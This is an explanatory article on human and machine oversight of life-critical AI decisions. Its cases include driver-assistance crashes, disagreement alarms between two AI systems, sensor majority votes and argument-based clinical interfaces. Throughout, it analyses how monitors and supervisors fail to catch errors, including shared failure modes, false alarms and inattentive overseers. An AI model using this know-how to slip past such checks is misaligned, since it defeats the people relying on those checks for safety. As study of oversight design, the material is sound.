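# Human supervision of life-critical AI decisions: disagreement alarms, argument-based interfaces and the evidence on whether oversight works

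## What it means for a person to supervise a machine's life-critical decisions

Human supervision of artificial intelligence means making a person responsible for watching an AI system and correcting its mistakes. Carmakers, hospitals and armed forces rely on it where a mistake can kill. Researchers disagree about how well it works and how to improve it, and some doubt that a low error rate is the right goal for it.

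The most familiar example is a car that steers itself. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise on. In this mode the car controls its steering and speed, and the driver can let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. A Honda was stopped in the lane ahead. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car had braked or steered away.

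The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes a straight, lit road with a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another motorist had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the console screen. In the last five seconds, a camera on the steering column recorded three glances at the road, totalling at most 0.4 seconds (another passage of the report gives about one second). The camera system had warned him twice in the half-minute before the crash, but in those last five seconds it classified him as attentive. A 0.2-second glance ahead was enough to reset its distraction timer.

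Braking for a stopped car at that speed is a life-critical decision, meaning that a single error is likely to injure or kill someone directly. This definition follows *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017), which deliberately excludes harms caused by a long chain of later events.

The Ford was also a black-box system to its driver, who could observe its outputs but could not inspect or understand its workings. He could feel where the car steered and read its speed, but he could not see which objects its sensors had detected. The owner's manual did not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Fridman and colleagues say such systems stay opaque because engineers find it hard to build ones that explain themselves and because companies are reluctant to reveal uncertainty and errors.

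The San Antonio driver was the supervisor, the person expected to catch and correct the machine's errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an effective supervisor needs, drawn from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control of their own faculties, and the motivation to do the job. The driver had a brake pedal and nearly 12,000 miles on the car, and investigators found no sign of alcohol or fatigue, but he did not know what was in front of him when it mattered.

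### Where the person stands

A supervisor is "in the loop" when they must approve each decision before it takes effect, like an officer who must confirm every target before a weapon fires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces one line of the phrase's history to autonomous weapons, where the human's task was to authorise consequential actions. People who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, which weakens what looks like the strictest arrangement available.

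The San Antonio driver was on the loop, meaning that he watched and could intervene, but the car acted without waiting for him. If a person on the loop is inattentive, the machine carries on, whereas an inattentive person in the loop might delay it.

Some supervisors see only the cases that a filter sends them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each a probability. Radiologists or emergency clinicians then review the flags. If a hospital let its clinicians read only flagged scans, nobody would catch the software's missed bleeds in time. Fridman's arguing machines also filter cases, sending the supervisor only those on which two systems disagree.

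People also supervise by setting rules beforehand. Ford's engineers chose the 65 mph limit because at long range a sign or a bridge support can look like a stopped car, and braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Long before the driver set out, their choice determined how the cruise control would respond to the Honda.

One organisation can use several of these roles at once. In Gaube and colleagues' CT example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the software's performance. This kind of work protects later patients more than the current one.

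### How supervision goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of oversight, cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that they made with AI assistance. (That is a share of the errors, which says nothing about how many there were.)

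Vigilance loss is a decline over time in a person's ability to notice rare events. Norman Mackworth's experiments with radar operators made it famous in the 1940s, and *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) applies it to drivers. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The paper cites an analysis of one partially automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 70 mph, that driver would watch for two to four hours without having to respond.

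The opposite failure is wrongful override, in which the supervisor replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 may be an example. A Tesla was running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, when its driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), this overrode the software, and the car hit a house at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, killing someone inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, so it is still an inference that the software would have done better without the override.

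The base rate, meaning how common the dangerous cases are among all cases, underlies all of these. People miss rare things more often than common ones. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that demanded immediate action. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and in 4% in another. When the drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed rare hazards at least twice as often as common ones, even among the quarter of clips that other drivers had rated most dangerous. When only 1% of clips contained hazards, viewers missed 57% of obvious ones. The NTSB cites this result to explain how the San Antonio driver could glance up and see nothing wrong. Similarly, *Individual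 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists, whose targets can be as rare as 0.3%.

Song and Wolfe attribute the effect mainly to a change in how people decide, with viewers demanding stronger evidence before calling something a hazard when hazards are rare. If they are right, a supervisor of a very reliable machine should miss more of its errors but also overturn fewer of its correct decisions.

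### The arithmetic of supervision

A short formula puts these failures on one scale:

$$\text{error after supervision} = e\,(1 - r\,d\,c) + (1 - e)\,q\,w$$

The machine makes errors at rate *e*. A share *r* of these errors reaches the person, who recognises each one with chance *d* and corrects a recognised error in time with chance *c*. Supervision therefore removes a share *rdc* of the machine's errors, and the first half of the formula counts those that remain. The second half counts the errors that the person adds by overriding correct decisions. The person reviews a share *q* of the machine's correct decisions and overrides each reviewed one with chance *w*.

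In an invented example, the machine errs in 2% of cases, *r* is 0.6, *d* is 0.7, *c* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.05. In 10,000 decisions the machine makes 200 errors. The person sees 120 of them, recognises 84 and corrects about 76 in time, which leaves about 124. The person also reviews 980 of the 9,800 correct decisions and spoils 49. The total falls only from 200 errors to about 173, or from 2% to 1.7%, even though the person corrects over a third of the machine's errors and looks diligent by any ordinary standard.

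The culprit is the base rate. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so a small chance of spoiling one weighs heavily. Changing the invented figures one situation at a time shows how easily supervision can do harm:

| Situation (invented figures) | Machine alone | Machine errors left | Errors added by the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.0% | 1.24% | 0.49% | 1.7% |
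| The person reviews every decision (*r* = *q* = 1) | 2.0% | 0.74% | 4.90% | 5.6% |
| The person is more suspicious (*d* = 0.9, *w* = 0.19) | 2.0% | 1.03% | 1.86% | 2.9% |
| The machine is twice as accurate (*e* = 1%) | 1.0% | 0.62% | 0.50% | 1.1% |

A person in the loop reviews every decision, and here that nearly triples the error rate. This figure is probably too harsh, since someone who approves decisions all day may overturn fewer of them than someone who sees only suspicious cases. Still, the review would reduce errors only if the supervisor overturned fewer than about 1.3% of the correct decisions. The last row illustrates a separate problem. With the other terms fixed, any machine that errs in fewer than about 1.3% of cases does better without this supervisor.

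The suspicious supervisor needs a little more explanation, because *d* and *w* do not move freely. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick signals out of noise, separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct decisions from the person's readiness to cry error. If *d* is the rate of hits and *w* the rate of false alarms, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(d) - z(w)$$

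where *z* converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. In the worked example *d* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.05 give a sensitivity of about 2.17. A supervisor who grows warier without becoming any better at telling the two apart can push *d* up to 0.9, but *w* then rises to about 0.19. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI work, makes the same point about examinations: a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Researchers can measure both sides, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does by recording how often people accept correct advice and, separately, how often they accept incorrect advice.

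Because *r*, *d* and *c* are multiplied, a weakness in any one of them also limits what the others can achieve. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-benefit payments in which no single case is life-critical, separates the chance that software flags a detectable error from the chance that a reviewer then fixes it. Raising either chance from 80% to 100% gave the same result, and even perfect flagging did not reduce the kinds of error that the software could not detect. In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was visible to the driver, so *r* was close to one. The driver did not recognise the danger, and recognising it in a final glance of 0.2 seconds would have left no time to act.

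The formula treats its terms as fixed, although a more sensitive filter would raise both *r* and *q*, and rarer errors would be harder to spot. It also counts every error as equally bad, which is plainly wrong for a weapon, because firing on something that isn't a target is a very different mistake from failing to fire on a real one. For decisions about whether to engage, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives each outcome its own positive or negative value. It derives the best threshold for action from those values, the base rate of real targets and the sensitivity of the detector. Where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a supervisor who raises the total number of errors may still be worth having if they prevent enough of the worse kind.

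### Which terms the four positions dispute

Fridman and colleagues argue that a second, independently trained system can find the cases that need a person, and therefore that *r* can be high while *q* stays low. Argument-based interfaces show the supervisor reasons for and against a decision. Their advocates expect those reasons to raise *d* without raising *w*.

More pessimistic researchers argue that supervision gives false assurance because *d* and *c* are much lower in practice than on paper. Mitchell and colleagues argue this about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and add that using automation erodes the skills needed to oversee it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers often build these systems to make better decisions than human experts, so it is unclear why an expert should be able to tell when the machine is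 wrong.

The remaining position is that a person must make the decision regardless of the error rate, for reasons such as accountability to the people whose lives are at stake. EU law requires only that a person be able to override the machine. Defenders of the first position could accept every number in the table, because they deny that the total determines who should decide.

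## The case for calling a person when two machines disagree

Fridman and colleagues accept that machine learning systems will keep making mistakes. They consider it very difficult to engineer out every error that results when such systems generalise from past examples to present cases. They see two ways to make a life-critical system acceptable despite these errors. Engineers can improve the machine until it is safe enough alone, which has been the focus of most machine learning research, or they can add a person and judge the two by their combined performance. Arguing machines take the second approach.

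The person then has to know when to look. Makers are reluctant to reveal their systems' uncertainty, so an alarm that depends on their cooperation may never be built. A disagreement alarm doesn't depend on it, because anyone who can observe a system's inputs and decisions can train a second system on the same task and compare their decisions. Fridman and colleagues imagined an after-market product that could supervise any carmaker's software this way and would improve as it gathered more driving data.

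The primary system and a secondary system, which engineers train without any interaction with the primary, each make a decision on the same task. The arbitrator measures how far apart the two outputs are and passes the case to a human supervisor if the difference exceeds the disagreement threshold, which designers set in advance. A lower threshold means fewer errors go undetected, but the supervisor has more cases to review.

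The "argument" between the two machines is a numerical difference between their outputs, and they exchange no reasons. In the car that Fridman's group built, the outputs were steering angles, and the driver saw two lines on a screen and a warning in red text. The warning did not indicate which system to believe or what either had detected, so the driver had to look at the road and work that out.

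The emphasis on the person came partly later. The first version of the work, from 2017, carried the subtitle *Perception-Control System Redundancy and Edge Case Discovery in Real-World Autonomous Driving*. It began from an old engineering rule, that if one system fails another must be ready to take over, and asked what could play that part for software that handles everything from seeing the road to turning the wheel. Others had suggested the driver or a remote operator. Fridman and colleagues suggested that a second machine could be the initial fallback, and could also warn of trouble ahead. The version that they presented at a computer vision workshop in 2019 has human supervision in its title and adds an experiment on photographs. (A research programme set up under a class-action settlement with Toyota paid for part of the work.)

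### Why keep the driver at all

Calling the driver makes sense only if the driver is likely to help, and Fridman (2018) argues in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* that this is so. He thinks that driving is very hard, that "humans are in fact great drivers", and that engineers can get people and machines to work together well. He takes the popular view of self-driving cars to be the opposite on all three points.

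The car industry sorts automation into six levels, from no automation to a car that never needs a driver. Fridman would keep only two categories, shared autonomy and full autonomy, because they require different capabilities to be exceptional. A fully autonomous car must handle the strangest 1% of situations by itself, so it needs exceptional sensors, maps and planning. With shared autonomy, these need only be good, but the car must be exceptional at sensing the driver's state, communicating with the driver and adapting to that particular person.

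Seven principles follow from this. The most relevant here is "Flaws Are Features". A company that aims for a perfect car has reasons to hide the car's flaws, and Fridman calls this one of the greatest design failings of earlier semi-autonomous cars. He wants the car to show its limits so that the driver learns where it is weak. Another principle is that the car should monitor the driver as rigorously as it monitors the road. The rest are keeping the driver in the loop, learning from data at every level, perceiving the road to inform the driver, personalising the car, and judging the whole experience instead of its components. Fridman takes personalisation far enough to compare the driver to a horse trainer, who is partly responsible for what the horse does. He adds that he does not mean this as a legal framework.

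His group built a prototype of this kind. It estimated the driver's gaze direction 30 times a second and combined what it detected inside and outside the car into one estimate of risk. The risk estimate rose if the driver kept glancing at a phone while steering by hand, or if a pedestrian appeared while the software was steering. The car also used arguing machines, and its secondary network learned from the driver's steering whenever the driver had control.

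Fridman found with the prototype that drawing the world as the car perceived it worked better than "warnings or ambiguous signals about system uncertainty". This is a difficulty for a disagreement alarm, because a red message that two systems disagree is such a warning. He gives no measurements for the comparison, so it is only a designer's experience, but it suggests that even the alarm's inventor did not expect it to be enough.

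Fridman argues that the choice between the two categories depends on whether it is easier to drive perfectly or to manage a person's trust and attention perfectly. He thinks managing trust and attention is by far the easier problem. His case therefore depends heavily on how attentive drivers of partly automated cars are, which his group examined in a separate study of Tesla drivers.

### The experiment on photographs

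Fridman and colleagues ran what they call a toy experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard benchmark in image recognition. The primary system was ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, which they treated as a black box. The secondary system was VGG-16, a somewhat older and less accurate network. Both networks labelled the 50,000 images in the validation set, and the arbitrator compared their top-ranked labels, which differed on 11,645 images, or 23.3%.

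The researchers then assumed that a human reviewer would label every disputed image correctly, but they did not test any reviewers.

They measured top-1 error, the share of images on which the network's first choice is wrong, and the more lenient top-5 error, the share on which the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses. For comparison, they also merged the two networks' predictions without any reviewer (an ensemble), and they gave the same perfect reviewer 11,645 images picked at random.

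| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Ensemble of the two, no reviewer | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Perfect reviewer, random images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Perfect reviewer, disputed images | 10.7% | 2.8% |

In the table's random baseline, a perfect reviewer relabels a quarter of the images, which lowers the top-5 error rate from 8.0% to 6.2%. Choosing that quarter by disagreement between the models instead lowers it to 2.8%, so the alarm contributes more than the extra labour does. The ensemble barely improves on ResNet-50 alone, so VGG-16 was far more useful for signalling when to ask a person than for averaging into the prediction.

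In the formula for error after supervision, *r* is the share of the machine's errors that reach the person. The experiment measured it at 57.6% for top-1 errors and 64.6% for top-5 errors. For the other human terms, it assumed a perfect reviewer who recognises and corrects every error and never spoils a correct label. That is generous for a task with 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. If the reviewer instead fixed 90% of the errors they saw and spoiled 5% of the correct labels they saw (both figures are invented), the top-5 error would be about 4.3%. This is still a large improvement on 8.0%, but about one and a half times the published 2.8%.

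Fridman and colleagues were surprised that the scheme worked so well with these two networks. The networks often failed on different images, even though both were built from the same kinds of layer and had learned from the same photographs. The researchers conclude that when two decision-makers are both very good at a task, their disagreements may be at least as informative as their agreements.

### The experiment on Tesla Autopilot

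The main experiment used driving data. The primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which relied on a single camera and software from Mobileye. The secondary system was a neural network that turned video directly into a steering angle, following a design that NVIDIA engineers had published in 2016.

Fridman and colleagues trained the network on video from 16 Teslas that MIT had fitted with recording equipment. They started with 420 hours in which Autopilot was in control, about 45 million frames. Most of these frames show a car going straight, so a network trained on all of them could do well by hardly ever turning. They therefore capped the number of frames for each degree of steering between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. This left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation, roughly one frame in 300.

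The researchers treated Autopilot's steering as the correct answer for each frame. They didn't have to label anything by hand, because they could presume the car was keeping its lane except during lane changes and disengagements, which they had on record. The secondary system therefore learned to steer by imitating the primary. The two never interacted, as the framework requires, but they can hardly be called independent.

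The network did not see ordinary pictures. The researchers tried five kinds of input, and a plain colour image gave the largest steering errors. Marking the edges in the image helped, and giving the network several moments in time helped more. The best input consisted of three difference images, each made by subtracting one video frame from another a third of a second later. If *F* is a frame and *t* the current moment, counted in frames at 30 per second, the input was

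$$I_t = \{F_{t-20} - F_{t-30},\;\; F_{t-10} - F_{t-20},\;\; F_t - F_{t-10}\}$$

Anything that stays the same between two frames cancels out, so whatever moves stands out, especially lane markings. The network turned these three images into one steering angle, using five layers that scan for visual patterns and four that combine the results.

The arbitrator then compared that angle with Autopilot's. It first cut off both angles at 10 degrees to either side, so that an angle of 25 degrees counted as 10, and divided by 10, which puts every value between −1 and 1. It took the difference for each frame and added up the differences over 30 frames, or one second. If *a* and *b* are the two scaled angles and the differences are absolute values, the sum is

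$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{30} |a_i - b_i|$$

and the arbitrator raised the alarm when *D* passed a threshold of 10. Spread over 30 frames, a sum of 10 is an average difference of one third, and one third of 10 degrees is about 3.3 degrees. The alarm therefore sounds when the two systems differ by more than about 3.3 degrees on average for one second. Larger differences get there faster. If Autopilot steers one degree left and the network four degrees right, the gap of five degrees adds 0.5 per frame and reaches the threshold after 20 frames, or two thirds of a second.

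The paper specifies "the difference" without mentioning absolute values. With signed differences, a network that steered right of Autopilot for half a second and then equally far left would produce a sum of zero and no alarm, so the sum presumably uses absolute values. The cut-off also hides some disagreements. If one system steers left by 12 degrees and the other by 40, both angles count as 10 and the systems appear to agree perfectly.

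The alarm compares only the two systems' steering. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford kept to its lane and failed to brake. A second system trained to keep the lane would presumably have steered straight on as well, so an alarm of this design would probably not have sounded.

### What the 90.4% means

To test the alarm, Fridman and colleagues needed moments when a person should have stepped in. They used the 6,500 disengagements in the data, some initiated by the driver and some by Autopilot. They treated all of them as signs of a scene that a person handled better, such as one with poor lane markings, a complicated merge or changing light. This is a rough measure of danger, since drivers also take the wheel to leave the motorway.

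The researchers defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before control was transferred plus the one second after. They sampled windows evenly from disengagement periods and from the rest of the driving, and had the arbitrator classify each one. The arbitrator could err by raising an alarm in an ordinary window or by failing to raise one in a disengagement window. Across the thresholds they tried, the lowest average of the two error rates was 0.096, at a threshold of 10. Subtracting that from one gives the 90.4% for which the paper is known.

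Fridman and colleagues describe the 90.4% figure in two different ways. In the body of the paper, it is the alarm's accuracy in predicting, from one second of Autopilot driving, whether a disengagement will follow within five seconds. In the abstract, it is the share of disengagements predicted, counting only those that human annotators had labelled as challenging. The share predicted doesn't account for false alarms, whereas the accuracy figure reflects the average of two error rates, one for missed disengagements and one for false alarms. That average, 9.6%, could come from missing 9.6% of disengagement windows and raising false alarms in 9.6% of ordinary ones, or from missing about 14% and raising false alarms in about 5%. The two descriptions match only if both error rates are the same.

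The accuracy reading is the better one because it fits the paper's method. But it applies to a test in which disengagement periods are as common as periods of ordinary driving, even though 6,500 six-second periods total less than 11 hours.

The last second of each disengagement period may also have raised the score, because the driver could already have been steering by then. The prototype, at least, treated the movement of the car's own steering as Autopilot's angle. If the recorded data worked the same way, some windows compared the network with a driver who had just taken the wheel. A large difference at that point is easy to detect but comes too late to help. It is unclear how much this raised the score, as it affects at most one second in six.

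### The prototype on the road

Fridman's group also put the system in a Tesla Model S. A webcam on the dashboard filmed the road, a small NVIDIA computer ran the network, and a custom connection to the car's internal data line supplied the actual steering angle. A 23-inch screen above the centre console showed the results. The process took less than 200 milliseconds from camera to screen, during which a car at 70 mph travels about six metres. The arbitrator can add a longer delay, because it sums differences over one second and a small but persistent gap takes most of that second to trigger the alarm.

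Fridman and colleagues report that during an evening rush-hour drive the system appeared to work reliably and helped warn the driver of difficult situations several times. They present this as a proof of concept. They did not measure how often the driver noticed the warnings or whether the warnings changed what the driver did.

A video of the drive shows the display a supervisor would have had to use. A pink line traced the network's steering and a cyan line the car's, and the words "disagreement detected" grew redder as the gap widened. In a note in the same video, Fridman and colleagues concede that this was "not an effective visualization" because it gives the false impression that the two systems disagree constantly. The flaw is in the display, not the method, but the driver learns of disagreements only through the display and will soon stop reading red text that appears all the time.

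In the video, Fridman calls Autopilot "by far the superior" of the two systems. The secondary network can still serve as a check, as VGG-16 did for ResNet-50 despite its lower accuracy, but many alarms will occur because the network is wrong and Autopilot is right. Both systems were built for motorways, and the network had learned to disagree about motorway problems such as worn lane markings and construction zones.

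Fridman also demonstrates the reverse arrangement, in which he steers by hand and the network acts as the supervisor. The alarm is calculated in the same way, by comparing his steering with the network's. A disagreement may mean that the scene is difficult or that he is distracted, and he thinks the car should warn him in either case.

### Disagreement as a way to find rare cases

Most driving is uneventful, and a network learns little from recordings of it. Engineers want rare, difficult scenes, called edge cases, but finding them by hand in millions of hours of video is impractical. Fridman and colleagues proposed using disagreement to find them. Two systems process the recordings, the arbitrator marks where they disagree, and engineers add those scenes to the training data. In the 2017 version, the researchers call this the central idea of the work. A company could also run a new steering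 system in the background alongside an established one and study where they differ before letting the new one steer a car.

This second use is much less demanding for people. The reviewer sits at a desk and has no five-second deadline, and a false alarm wastes some labelling time but endangers no one. If the alarm misses an edge case, it may catch a similar one on another drive. Accuracy that would be doubtful for warning a driver can therefore be good enough for sorting video.

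Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have built this loop into a test car, a Volkswagen ID.3. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes how the car records sensor data whenever a monitor flags a problem with the perception software's output. One monitor compares two AI models. Another checks for scenes unlike anything in the training data. In a car park, it flagged a pedestrian lying on the ground, a posture absent from the training data, and the car made an emergency stop and saved the scene. After retraining on that scene, the model recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer flagged a problem. The test demonstrates the loop with one scene and one retraining, but it doesn't show how well the model would recognise other people in other postures.

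### Other ways to raise the alarm

Warnings can also come from a predictor trained on a single driving system's failures. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, suspected that failures cluster in certain conditions, such as complex intersections, heavy traffic and bad weather. They compared a driving model's choices with what human drivers had done in the same scenes, scored each discrepancy as a failure, and trained a predictor to estimate the score from the scene. The predictor could then give the driver an early warning. Their method learns from disagreement between machine and human, whereas Fridman's detects disagreement between machines. It needs a record of the model's past failures, and a new record each time the maker changes the model.

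Disagreement can also come from copies of one system. Engineers train the same steering network several times from different starting points and treat the spread of the answers as a measure of doubt. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested such groups in a driving simulator at a constant 30 mph. In the most extreme unfamiliar conditions, judged on the second before each failure, a group of five networks caught every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were genuine. A group of 50 caught every failure with no false alarms. SelfOracle, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images instead, also caught every failure, and 73% of its alarms were genuine.

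These results support the idea that disagreement rises before a failure, but they are less encouraging about using it to alert a person. Earlier work in the same simulator indicated that three seconds is enough time to avoid a failure at that speed, but one second may well be too little for a distracted driver. Running 50 networks simultaneously also requires a lot of computing power for a car. The copies must be trained from the original design, so an outsider could not apply the method to a carmaker's system without access to that design.

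### Letting software settle the disagreement

When two systems disagree, something has to break the tie. Fridman's framework uses a person, while many car engineers have preferred a third machine.

The reasoning appears in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the work of researchers at Mobileye, the company behind the vision software in Fridman's Teslas. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) begins with a problem of proof. To show by testing alone that a car makes dangerous sensing mistakes rarely enough, a company would need more than a billion hours of driving, or about a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The proposed way out is to build three subsystems on different technologies and go with the majority. The majority overlooks an object only if at least two subsystems overlook it. Suppose each does so with probability at most *p*, and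 any two do so together with probability at most *c p*², where *c* is 1 if their errors are unrelated and larger if they tend to coincide. There are three possible pairs, so

$$P(\text{majority misses the object}) \le 3\,c\,p^2$$

If each subsystem misses one object in 10,000 and *c* is 1, the majority misses at most three in 100 million. If *c* is 100, the bound rises to three in a million. Developers can then test each subsystem separately in a feasible number of hours, provided that someone also establishes *c*. On its website, Mobileye describes a later arrangement with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It multiplies the two subsystems' separate chances of missing a critical object to get the combined chance, which amounts to setting *c* to 1. This is more plausible for different sensors than for two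 networks using the same kind of camera.

BMW uses a majority vote in a production car. Its Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can leave many moderate failures for the driver to correct only if the driver is watching. When the driver may look away, the system has to catch its own errors within the time available.

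They illustrate the vote with a simplified example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated chances of a miss are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that the vote fails is

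$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about one in 90,000. Engineers who tested the whole car without looking inside would need around 100,000 faultless stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data. The vote protects against the opposite mistake too, because one sensor that reports an imaginary pedestrian cannot make the car brake by itself. Two systems cannot offer both protections. If either one can trigger the brakes, false alarms multiply, and if both must agree, misses do.

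In the production car, one channel normally drives, using all sensors together and aiming for a comfortable ride, while separate safety checks run on the individual sensors. If the car violates two or more of these checks, software switches to a safe fallback path. Werling and colleagues also write that BMW trains its camera, lidar and radar networks on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. This is stricter independence than Fridman's group had in either of its experiments. The driver still has a role, but a different one. In their example, the car responds to extreme weather or a broken component by asking the driver to take over or by bringing itself to a safe stop.

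The software in the Clausthal car had to act on a disagreement between two models with no third system to break the tie. The researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model registered a few scattered points and no vehicle. Once the poster came within the zone that the car needed to keep clear, the monitor detected the mismatch and made an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues compare objects, whereas Fridman compared steering angles, so their alarm could in principle react to a stopped car that only one model detects. The car did not need to know which model was right because stopping was safe either way, which is true in a car park but not on a motorway. The design does include a remote operator, who watches several vehicles and takes over when the software cannot resolve a problem. The published test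 was qualitative and covered two staged scenes, so it provides no error rates.

A machine arbitrator reacts in a fraction of a second and doesn't get distracted, but it has weaknesses of its own. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes several in a comparison of such designs. A single checking channel can't detect the main channel's mistake if it makes the same mistake at the same time. If the checker is prone to false alarms, the car repeatedly switches to its fallback mode unnecessarily, and the fallback usually drives worse.

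The newest example also keeps the human supervisor. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA software in which an AI system trained end to end drives the car while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low. The evaluator is software and, as Huang described it, responds to the machine's own uncertainty, a signal that Fridman expected makers to keep to themselves. NVIDIA built both systems and can read that signal directly, so it has less need to use disagreement as a substitute.

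The driver of the CLA must still watch the road the whole time. In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco reported on a test ride in October 2026. The system was already on sale in China and North America, and a trial for selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich was due by the end of the year. During the ride, the system handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and the yellow lane markings of a construction site without anyone having to intervene. But on one right turn it pulled across so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car.

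## The case for showing the person reasons for and against

A disagreement alarm directs supervisors to a difficult case but does not help them decide it. That may be enough in a car, because a driver who looks up can usually see where the lane goes. But a doctor who learns only that two programs disagree about a brain tumour would have to go back through the scans, the guidelines and the patient's history without knowing which of them caused the disagreement.

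Researchers who favour argument-based interfaces want to give her reasons that she can check. Their case rests on three premises:

1. The supervisor knows something relevant that the machine does not.
2. Reasons expose where the machine went wrong.
3. Checking a reason takes less work than doing the task again.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the supervisor's knowledge matters. A program recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats well. The physician knows of a contraindication, a fact about this patient that makes the drug unsafe. She enters it as an objection to the claim that the drug would work well, which can reverse the recommendation. An alarm would not have let her add this information.

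The premise about exposing errors is less secure, because a good explanation can make a bad decision look sound. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) ask how far explanations explain a decision and how far they merely argue for it. They compare the supervisor to a judge who has heard only one side. The designs below therefore show reasons against a decision as well as for it.

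Some tasks make a machine's reasons easier to check than others. Reingold and colleagues contrast solving a maze, where anyone can follow a proposed path and see that it reaches the exit, with spotting fake hotel reviews, where a program can highlight suspicious words but the words don't prove that a review is fake. Most medical reasons are more like the highlighted words, since a symptom usually fits several diseases. Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments takes longer than working without them.

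### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. He thinks most decision-support software works like Bluster, and that its users either fixate on the recommendation or ignore it.

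His alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The software highlights the three most likely without choosing between them. The doctor picks one to explore, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The software lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (the lesion is asymmetric and itchy, and has recently changed colour). The doctor can do the same for any other diagnosis before deciding.

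This display encourages the doctor to judge the disease, which she trained to do, whereas an ordinary explanation encourages her to judge the program's reasoning. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

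Software needs some way of deciding which facts count for a diagnosis and how much. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which describes a working tool for skin-cancer images, uses a measure called weight of evidence. If *h* is a diagnosis and *e* a piece of evidence, the usual definition is

$$\text{weight}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

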